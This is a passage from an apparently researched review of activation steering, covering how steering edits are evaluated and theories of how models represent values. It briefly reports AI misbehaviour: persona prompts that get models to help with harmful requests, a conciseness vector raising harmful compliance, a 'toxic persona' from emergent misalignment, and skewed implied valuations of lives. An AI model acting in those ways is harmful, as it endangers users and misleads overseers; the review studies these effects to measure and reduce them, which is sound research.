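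These findings are correlations from one model and one question format. Bas and Novak measured the raw size of the separation, scored open-ended text, and found almost no relation between that size and steering success. Raw size ignores the spread within each group, which may explain the disagreement. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a different geometric measure, how closely other features surround a sparse autoencoder feature. The correlation between this measure and the steering strength required was −0.29 in a model with 2 billion weights and −0.55 in one with 9 billion. That is enough to rank features roughly by difficulty but not to predict the strength each one needs. Directional agreement and d′ take little computation, so they are useful for discarding poor vectors early, but they can't replace the count on new prompts.

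### Different prompts

In the second test, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, then applied vectors made without those instructions. Behaviours that were easy to steer before mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is inconvenient because developers often want to use a vector precisely when the model behaves unusually.

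A trait score can stay the same when the format changes, even as the text gets much worse. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures and repeated some of the tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the requested concept, for relevance to the user's instruction and for fluency. In Gemma 2 2B, vectors made by averaging differences raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. However, relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58.

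Subbiah's writing-style vectors also weakened when the task changed to emails and summaries. A developer therefore needs to test the kinds of text that users will request, and to look at the worst result as well as the average. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) includes the worst result in its scoring. An edit must first work on ordinary prompts, then preserve the model's usefulness, then keep its effect under the most damaging of a set of altered conditions. Some edits that looked good on ordinary prompts failed at the last stage.

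### Decisions and reasons

To test decisions, a developer needs questions where honesty conflicts with another goal. For example, a user selling a car with a faulty gearbox asks the model to write the advertisement. A steered model might say how much it values openness and still leave out the fault. The score should depend only on whether the advertisement mentions the fault, because a judge asked to rate the honesty of the whole reply could easily reward the talk about openness.

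In the fourth test, the model reasons before it chooses. The developer removes the final choice, gives the reasoning to a reader who doesn't know which version of the model wrote it, and asks which option the reasoning supports. The developer then counts how often the reader's answer differs from the model's choice. Such mismatches sometimes occur in unsteered models too, so the developer measures how much the rate increases after steering. If it rose from 4% to 20%, the edit would be acting largely on the answer and leaving much of the reasoning unchanged.

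Few researchers run either test. Yang and colleagues used 15 measures, none of which covers either test. The contrastive weight steering experiments are an exception. In those experiments, editing weights changed the content of answers, while persona vectors mostly changed the tone.

### Side effects

The fifth and sixth tests need separate measurements because values can shift while ability stays the same. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered three models toward or away from traits such as refusal, bias and hallucination, and measured how much other behaviour changed. Social behaviour and moral judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case.

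An edit may also affect a trait that has no obvious connection with the intended one. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a vector for concise answers made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests more often. The fifth test should therefore include refusal of harmful requests for any edit. It should also include the traits that a careless set of examples would have mixed in with the intended one. For honesty, these might be bluntness, length and pessimism.

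Yang and colleagues found that weak steering can also have good side effects, sometimes raising scores on unrelated tests. When they reversed the vector, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, so a small disturbance alone did not explain them.

### Scores from model judges

Most of these studies use another language model as a judge to score the text. Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. If it mislabels 6% of answers regardless of content, a true rise in the share of honest answers from 10% to 14% is measured as a rise from 14.8% to 18.3%, which is slightly too small but in the right direction.

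The judge's mistakes are more serious when the edit itself causes them. Suppose none of the answers is honest, but the judge marks 2% of short answers and 12% of long ones as honest. A vector that only turns short answers into long ones would then appear to raise honesty by ten percentage points. To look for this kind of bias, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) alters answers without improving them, by adding a few explanatory phrases, a plausible academic citation or some scholarly vocabulary. A developer can make the same changes to unsteered answers and check whether the trait score shifts.

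The judge's setup can also bias the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines biases from the wording and examples in the scoring prompt, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines the influence of an earlier score that is still in the judge's context. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that steering studies typically use a single judge, which sometimes belongs to the model family that wrote the training or test data and may favour that family's habits. It is safer to hide which answers are steered, score each in a fresh conversation and repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer.

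People should also label a sample of the answers. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of answers. But the judge only had to sort them into normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, which is much easier than deciding how honest an answer is. The sample should include steered and unsteered answers, with agreement reported separately for each, since a judge can be accurate overall and still be biased toward one kind.

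### Random vectors and plain prompts

Adding random vectors shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, and averaging over several is more reliable than using one. A vector no better than random would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random vectors of the same length. Yang and colleagues used a stricter control, shuffling the labels on the training examples before computing the vector. The resulting vector reflects the examples' style and subject matter but not the intended contrast. Vectors made this way tend to be short, so they need to be rescaled to the length of the real one.

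Steering has done less well on the eighth test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the prompting instruction for each concept, while the other methods learned from up to 144 examples. The researchers then used each method to add the concept to responses to ordinary requests. A judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. The researchers chose each steering strength using half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

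| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained adjustments to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

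These figures average the two layers tested in each model. Prompting tied with LoReFT in the small model and scored much higher in the large one. The average-difference vector, the kind used in most of the experiments on values, scored less than a quarter as much as a prompt in the large model. But it was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so success at detection is poor evidence that a vector will steer a model.

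This may not apply to values, for two reasons. First, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which tend to concern particular words and topics. Second, their negative examples answered different requests from the positive ones, so the subtraction couldn't cancel the subject matter pair by pair. Yang and colleagues removed the second problem by using matched pairs, but the average-difference vector still raised the concept score in Gemma 2 2B by only 0.31, compared with 0.96 for a prompt.

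Better steering methods have since narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features more carefully and came close to LoRA's score, though that is still below prompting. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* learns to imitate how strongly a prompt would push each token. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on personas but did worse on complex instructions. When Yang and colleagues tested one version of it in Gemma 2 2B, it raised the concept score by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. Across both models they tested, every activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt also had larger side effects overall.

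Steering does better on broad traits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested personality traits at three levels of detail. The broadest level might call for autonomy, the next for autonomy expressed through self-directed choices, and the narrowest for the word "self-authored". These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, again a harmonic mean but this time out of 4:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
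|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Written prompt | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Values such as honesty and kindness resemble the first two columns more than the third. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its steering method did worse than prompting on AxBench but better in all three models on truthfulness, the Big Five personality traits and emotion. Prompting is therefore a strong baseline for values, but other methods can outperform it.

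The vector should be compared with a good prompt. Yang and colleagues tried both a fixed template and an instruction that a language model had written for each concept. In Gemma 2 2B, the template raised the concept score by 0.77, compared with 0.96 for the written instruction, and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. A vector therefore needs to beat the written instruction, not just the template. Prompts may also be harder to beat in larger models, since prompting was the only method on AxBench that improved greatly between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions.

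## What the results imply about how values are represented

The effects of small additions combine in almost any network, whatever its activations stand for. So even if adding an honesty vector and a kindness vector makes a model both more honest and kinder, the model may not store the two values as separate directions.

### Why small additions combine anyway

Let f(h) be the logit that the rest of the network computes for some token from an activation *h*. If f is smooth, adding *a* times a vector *u* and *b* times a vector *v* gives approximately

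f(h + au + bv) ≈ f(h) + a·f_u + b·f_v + ½a²·f_uu + ½b²·f_vv + ab·f_uv

Here f_u is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along *u*, and f_uv is the rate at which f_u changes along *v*. The terms in a² and b² would appear even if the developer used each vector alone. Only the last term, the cross term, depends on both vectors, so it measures interference.

Halving both coefficients halves the main effects but quarters the cross term. Suppose f_u and f_v are both 1, f_uv is −0.5 and the squared terms are zero:

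| Both coefficients | Sum of the separate effects | Cross term | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.005 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

At a strength of 0.1, the vectors lose 2.5% of their effect, and at a strength of 4 they cancel completely. The same would happen with two random vectors in a smooth network with random weights, so we can't learn anything about how the model represents honesty or kindness from success at small strengths.

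Success at large strengths is more informative, because steering vectors often have to be as long as the activation itself, and at that length the cross term can be large. Success across contexts is also informative, because f_u depends on *h*. Smoothness makes effects add up around any one activation, but it doesn't make *u* have the same effect around different ones. Few directions raise honesty in a legal letter, a joke and a Korean email alike.

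As with task vectors, the effects of value vectors can add up without being separate. If the honesty vector also makes replies colder, that coldness adds up too. Evidence about how values are represented therefore has to come from strong edits that keep their intended effects, and few others, in varied contexts. The results are mixed by that standard, since about a quarter of the trait pairs that researchers tested at full strength in Qwen3-8B lost both traits.

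### Reading a value and writing one

Researchers look for values inside a model in two ways. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses w·h to predict whether a text is honest, where *h* is the model's activation, or they add a vector *v* to the activation and observe what the model does. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that *w* and *v* are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

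Suppose an engineer rewrites a network so that it stores the second of two numbers at ten times its original size and divides it by ten wherever a later layer uses it. The network behaves exactly as before. But a steering vector of (1, 1) must become (1, 10) to have the same effect, and a probe of (1, 1) must become (1, 0.1) to give the same reading, so the cosine between the steering vector and the probe falls from 1 to about 0.2.

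Comparing the angles of probes and steering vectors therefore makes sense only if there is a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that the standard design permits any such change of coordinates at certain points inside the attention layers, so angles there describe one set of weights rather than the function the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, where most steering takes place, so they don't rule out comparing angles there.

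Yao and colleagues also describe a well-known study of refusal that used one vector in two ways. The researchers added the vector at its full length and, separately, removed everything in the activations that lay along its line. Only the first operation depends on the vector's length. Both worked, and the study reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object that the "direction" belongs to a different mathematical space in each, so the two results don't automatically support one claim.

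On AxBench, average-difference vectors were among the best at detecting concepts but poor at producing them. A probe can succeed by picking up information that later layers never use.

### Four accounts

Researchers have put forward four main accounts of what lies behind the successes and failures of addition. The accounts overlap, since a character or a utility could itself correspond to a direction, but they lead to different expectations:

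| Account | Addition should work | Addition should fail | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept is a direction | For traits that can vary independently, even at high strength | For traits that constrain each other, such as "concise" and "thorough" | Independent traits interfere even when the vectors are accurate |
| Directions overlap in a way that differs between inputs | On average, over many prompts | On individual prompts, unpredictably | A simple measurement of the activations predicts which prompts will respond |
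| Traits belong to whole characters | When some familiar character has both traits | When a developer wants one trait without its usual companions | Strong edits change one trait and leave its companions alone |
| The model has a utility function | When an edit changes what an outcome is worth, which should shift every choice involving it | When an edit changes the wording of answers but not the utilities | Preferences don't follow the amount of the valued feature, or don't affect other behaviour |

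### Concepts as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions. The first is that pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ by parallel vectors. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a vector changes one concept without changing others.

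The three versions meet at the model's last step, where the logit of a word *y* is the product λ·γ(y). Here λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then

λ · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) )

Adding c·s to λ changes the log-odds between two words by c times the dot product of *s* with the difference between their γ vectors. This is exact because the logits are linear in λ. An ideal gender vector *s* has a positive dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) and a dot product of zero with γ(King) − γ(king), since "King" and "king" differ only in capitalization. Adding it can therefore shift the odds between "queen" and "king" by any amount without changing the odds between "King" and "king".

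This can work only for pairs of concepts that are *causally separable*, meaning that each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable because each language has a word for each gender, as in "king" and "queen" or "roi" and "reine". Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't change in both ways at once.

The problem with coordinates returns here. Stretching all the γ vectors and shrinking λ to match leaves every probability the same, so training doesn't settle which concepts are perpendicular. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.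 This leads to

⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ₂

where Cov(γ) describes how the vocabulary's word vectors vary together. The assumption leaves some freedom, and the researchers take the simplest option. Multiplying a direction for reading a concept by Cov(γ)⁻¹ then turns it into a direction for writing it.

They tested 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, on the 7B version of Llama 2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the direction computed from the other pairs much better than random differences did. A direction for French versus Spanish also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction didn't. After "Long live the", increasing the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

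They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Chance explains some of it, since two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

The theory also doesn't directly cover values such as honesty and kindness, because it is limited to concepts with clear pairs of words. It applies to the final activation, whereas developers usually steer values in the middle layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives some reason to expect linear structure more widely. It analyses a simplified model of language and finds that predicting the next token, together with the usual training algorithm, favours linear representations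 in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular.

Arithmetic can also fail because activations mix several kinds of information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens minus Greece plus Poland, which should give Warsaw. They ran each place name through Llama 2 7B after the words "She travelled to", then added and subtracted the resulting activations. At best, about 50% of the answers were right.

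They then filtered the activations through a matrix built from the attention heads that copy a word's meaning. Accuracy rose to about the level the model reaches when prompted with the analogies. For analogies about word form, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", they used the heads that copy exact text instead, and accuracy rose from about 30% to about 80%. The activations already contained the linear structure, but in a part that was obscured in sums of the unfiltered activations.

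A failed sum of raw vectors is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the vectors may still combine within some subspace. This also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since there is always another subspace to try. A fair test for values would choose the subspace using one set of traits and then check whether a different set combines within it.

### Directions that overlap

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular. Its counterexample is a model with two-dimensional activations and three properties that vary independently. A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product, so changing one of the three properties must disturb another. The same is true of any model with more independent concepts than dimensions.

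The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the disturbance is. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, so the overlap between any two may be tiny. The overlap matters more if many concepts are active at once and their small overlaps add up.

The hypothesis goes on to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. Suppose that making a certain reply honest means moving its activation by (3, 0), which the paper calls the axis for that input. The same move can be made up of different concepts in different replies:

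| | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | honesty (2, 1), bluntness (1, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Second reply | honesty (2, 1), warmth (0.5, 1), pessimism (0.5, −2) | (3, 0) |

The "cylinder" consists of the axis and the plane around it, which has some sectors that help the intended concept and others that hinder it. A steering vector averaged over many other replies will usually be slightly off the axis. In the first reply, an upward error reinforces honesty and a downward error reinforces bluntness. In the second, an upward error may bring out warmth instead. A developer who knows only the total can't tell the two replies apart, and so can't predict the effect of the error.

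The researchers looked for this structure around individual prompts. They trained vectors to make the model produce a chosen sentence, then measured how probable the sentence became as they moved the activation in different directions around the axis. As they pushed the activation further along the axis, the helpful and unhelpful sectors stayed in roughly the same places.

The cylinder account's predictions were also tested on 100 concepts in two small models. When a steering vector kept more of its off-axis part, the concept appeared at a lower strength, but the text also broke down at a lower strength. Prompts with similar axes didn't respond at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero). Both results could occur without cylinders. The off-axis part could contain information about the concept along with noise, and the lack of correlation fits any account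 in which individual prompts' responses are hard to predict.

The hypothesis fits two earlier findings. Vectors that work on average push many prompts the wrong way, and directional agreement helps predict which behaviours will respond, but not which prompts will.

Braun instead concludes from the same unreliability that a constant shift is too simple to match behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. For example, Yao and colleagues cite work in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction is enough to represent them. On that circle, moving from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday requires pushes in nearly opposite directions, although both add one day. If a value were represented this way, no fixed vector could increase it everywhere, even one computed from better training examples.

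### Traits as parts of a character

The third account starts from the fact that pretrained models learn to continue text by all sorts of writers and speakers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the characters that three open chat models can play. The researchers prompted each model to act as 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and had each character answer the same 240 questions under five prompts. They then averaged the activations to get a vector for each character that the model played convincingly enough.

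Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among characters. The direction that captured the most variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and it was very similar in all three models. The models' ordinary assistant character was almost at the consultant end of this direction but near the middle of the others.

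The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average of the other characters. They steered along it in both directions:

- **Toward the assistant.** The models resisted prompts that tell them to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, those prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. The steered models mostly didn't refuse but gave a harmless answer to the question.
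- **Away from the assistant.** Told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally said that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

A single vector thus changed the model's name, past, style and willingness to do harm. The account predicts this because characters come with bundles of traits. Some of these traits were already bundled together before chat training. When the researchers steered the pretrained versions of two models along the axis, continuations of "My job is to" mentioned more helping professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings.

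OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment support the same conclusion. Subtracting a single "toxic persona" direction worked well across versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, which would be surprising if each kind had taught the model a separate bad habit. Training seems instead to have strengthened a character that the model could already play, though several bad habits could share a direction without that direction representing a complete character.

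Models can also leave the assistant character without any steering. In simulated conversations, requests for coding help kept them near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Replies from characters further from the assistant were more often harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

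Lu and colleagues used this to design a conditional form of addition, *activation capping*:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a threshold set at a typical value for the assistant. If τ is 5 and the activation measures 3 along the axis, the software adds 2. If it measures 7, the software adds nothing. Capping several neighbouring layers cut harmful responses to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

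Still, the axis does not measure how good a character is. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often, so a developer would need other directions to separate them. In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish the characters explained only between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably concerns content and grammar.

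The prompts asked for whole characters, so the method was likely to find them. However, when the researchers repeated the procedure with 240 single traits, they found a similar pattern, with "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. Traits therefore seem to cluster, as the account requires.

Pairs of steering vectors give this idea less support. Combining anger with evil failed in Qwen3-8B, as did combining evil with sarcasm, even though fiction has many angry villains and sarcastic ones. The vectors may have been too strong together.

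### A utility function

Adding values together would be easiest to interpret if the model already ranked outcomes by a single number. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models come close to this. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

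They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with variance σ², and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example,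 GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

If these utilities guide behaviour and consist of separate terms for separate values, increasing one term should shift all the related choices consistently. The probes don't establish this, since they only read the model's activations without changing them. Mazeika and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They retrained a model so that its utilities matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

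Critics have focused on how the researchers obtained the preferences. Asking each question with the options in both orders keeps a habit of answering "A" from counting as a preference, because a model that always answers "A" ends up at 50%, which the formula treats as indifference. But the models could not decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that two options were equal or that it depended, and neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of stated preferences.

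*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisits the finding about lives in different countries and reports that the results can be very different depending on whether the scale includes a neutral option. In its other tests, reversing the order of survey answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries.

A second criticism concerns whether the preferences extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the weakest to the strongest form of whatever made it desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that values the feature should choose the outcome at least as often each time the feature gets stronger. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 did so across all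 seven versions:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven counts as a failure. Even so, the largest model was less consistent than the middle one, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. All three models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. So if a developer tests a steering edit only on immediate answers, the edit may be acting on preferences that change once the model reasons.

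The third criticism is that the preferences may not motivate anything. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) and a summary of the same work, *do llms have desires*, describe an experiment with seven models. The researchers measured each model's preferences in the usual way. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation, and told it that a good result would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of its ranking.

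The preferred outcomes didn't reliably improve any model's work on any task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Telling the models to try harder did improve their work, so they had room to do better. Harmful outcomes, such as funding bioweapons, made their work worse. One reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did change the models' behaviour.

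These results support a narrower version of the account. A fitted utility can summarise how a model chooses between named outcomes and, to some extent, what it picks when no options are listed. It is much less clear that the utility generalises as a person's values would, or that it affects how the model does other work. A steering vector that changes answers to "Which would you prefer?" may therefore leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

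### Why no vector is "the" honesty direction

Even if one of these accounts is right, finding a vector that works doesn't identify the direction the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for small edits. To a first approximation, adding α*v* to an activation changes the logits by α*Jv*, where *J* is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. If a nonzero vector *v*₀ has no effect on the logits (*Jv*₀ = 0), then *v* plus any multiple of *v*₀ has the same effect as *v*, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

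Suppose an activation (x, y, z) produces two logits, x + z and y + z. Adding the vector (1, 1, −1) to the activation changes neither logit. Steering with (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting (1, 1, −1) from that steering vector gives (0, −1, 1), which has the same effect on both logits. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, but nobody could tell from the output which one was used.

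Like the earlier argument about small additions, the proof ignores higher-order terms. It also requires a v₀ that has no effect on the logits, but *J* is different for every prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Testing on varied prompts can therefore rule out some of the alternatives. A real model has more logits than activation dimensions, so there may be no vector with exactly zero effect, only many with very little. The researchers estimated the number of such directions from how activations vary, but acknowledge that they haven't verified that these are the directions with little effect on the logits.

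The experiments covered five traits in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the usual cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But the outputs did change. When the random vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as steering had. The experiments therefore show that many vectors can produce nearly the same score for formality or truthfulness, but not that they produce identical behaviour.

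Braun's different training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is better evidence than the most striking case, in which two sentiment vectors for Llama, made by different methods, had a cosine of −0.54 and still produced similar scores. Those scores could also be similar if neither vector moved sentiment very much.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. A model's behaviour could then determine whether a concept has a linear representation, even though it doesn't determine a single vector for that concept.

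The results give developers less reason to trust the angles between vectors. A low cosine between two honesty vectors doesn't show that the model has two kinds of honesty. An honesty vector and a kindness vector at right angles may still interfere with each other, because another honesty vector that works equally well might lie at a different angle to the kindness vector.

Second, vectors that look equivalent alone can behave differently when combined with others. Adding v₀ to an honesty vector has no first-order effect, but the cross term between v₀ and a kindness vector may not be zero. One way to choose between candidate vectors is therefore to combine each with vectors for other values, at full strength and in varied contexts. Until a vector has passed tests like these, it is more accurate to call it "a vector that raised honesty scores on these prompts" than "the honesty direction".
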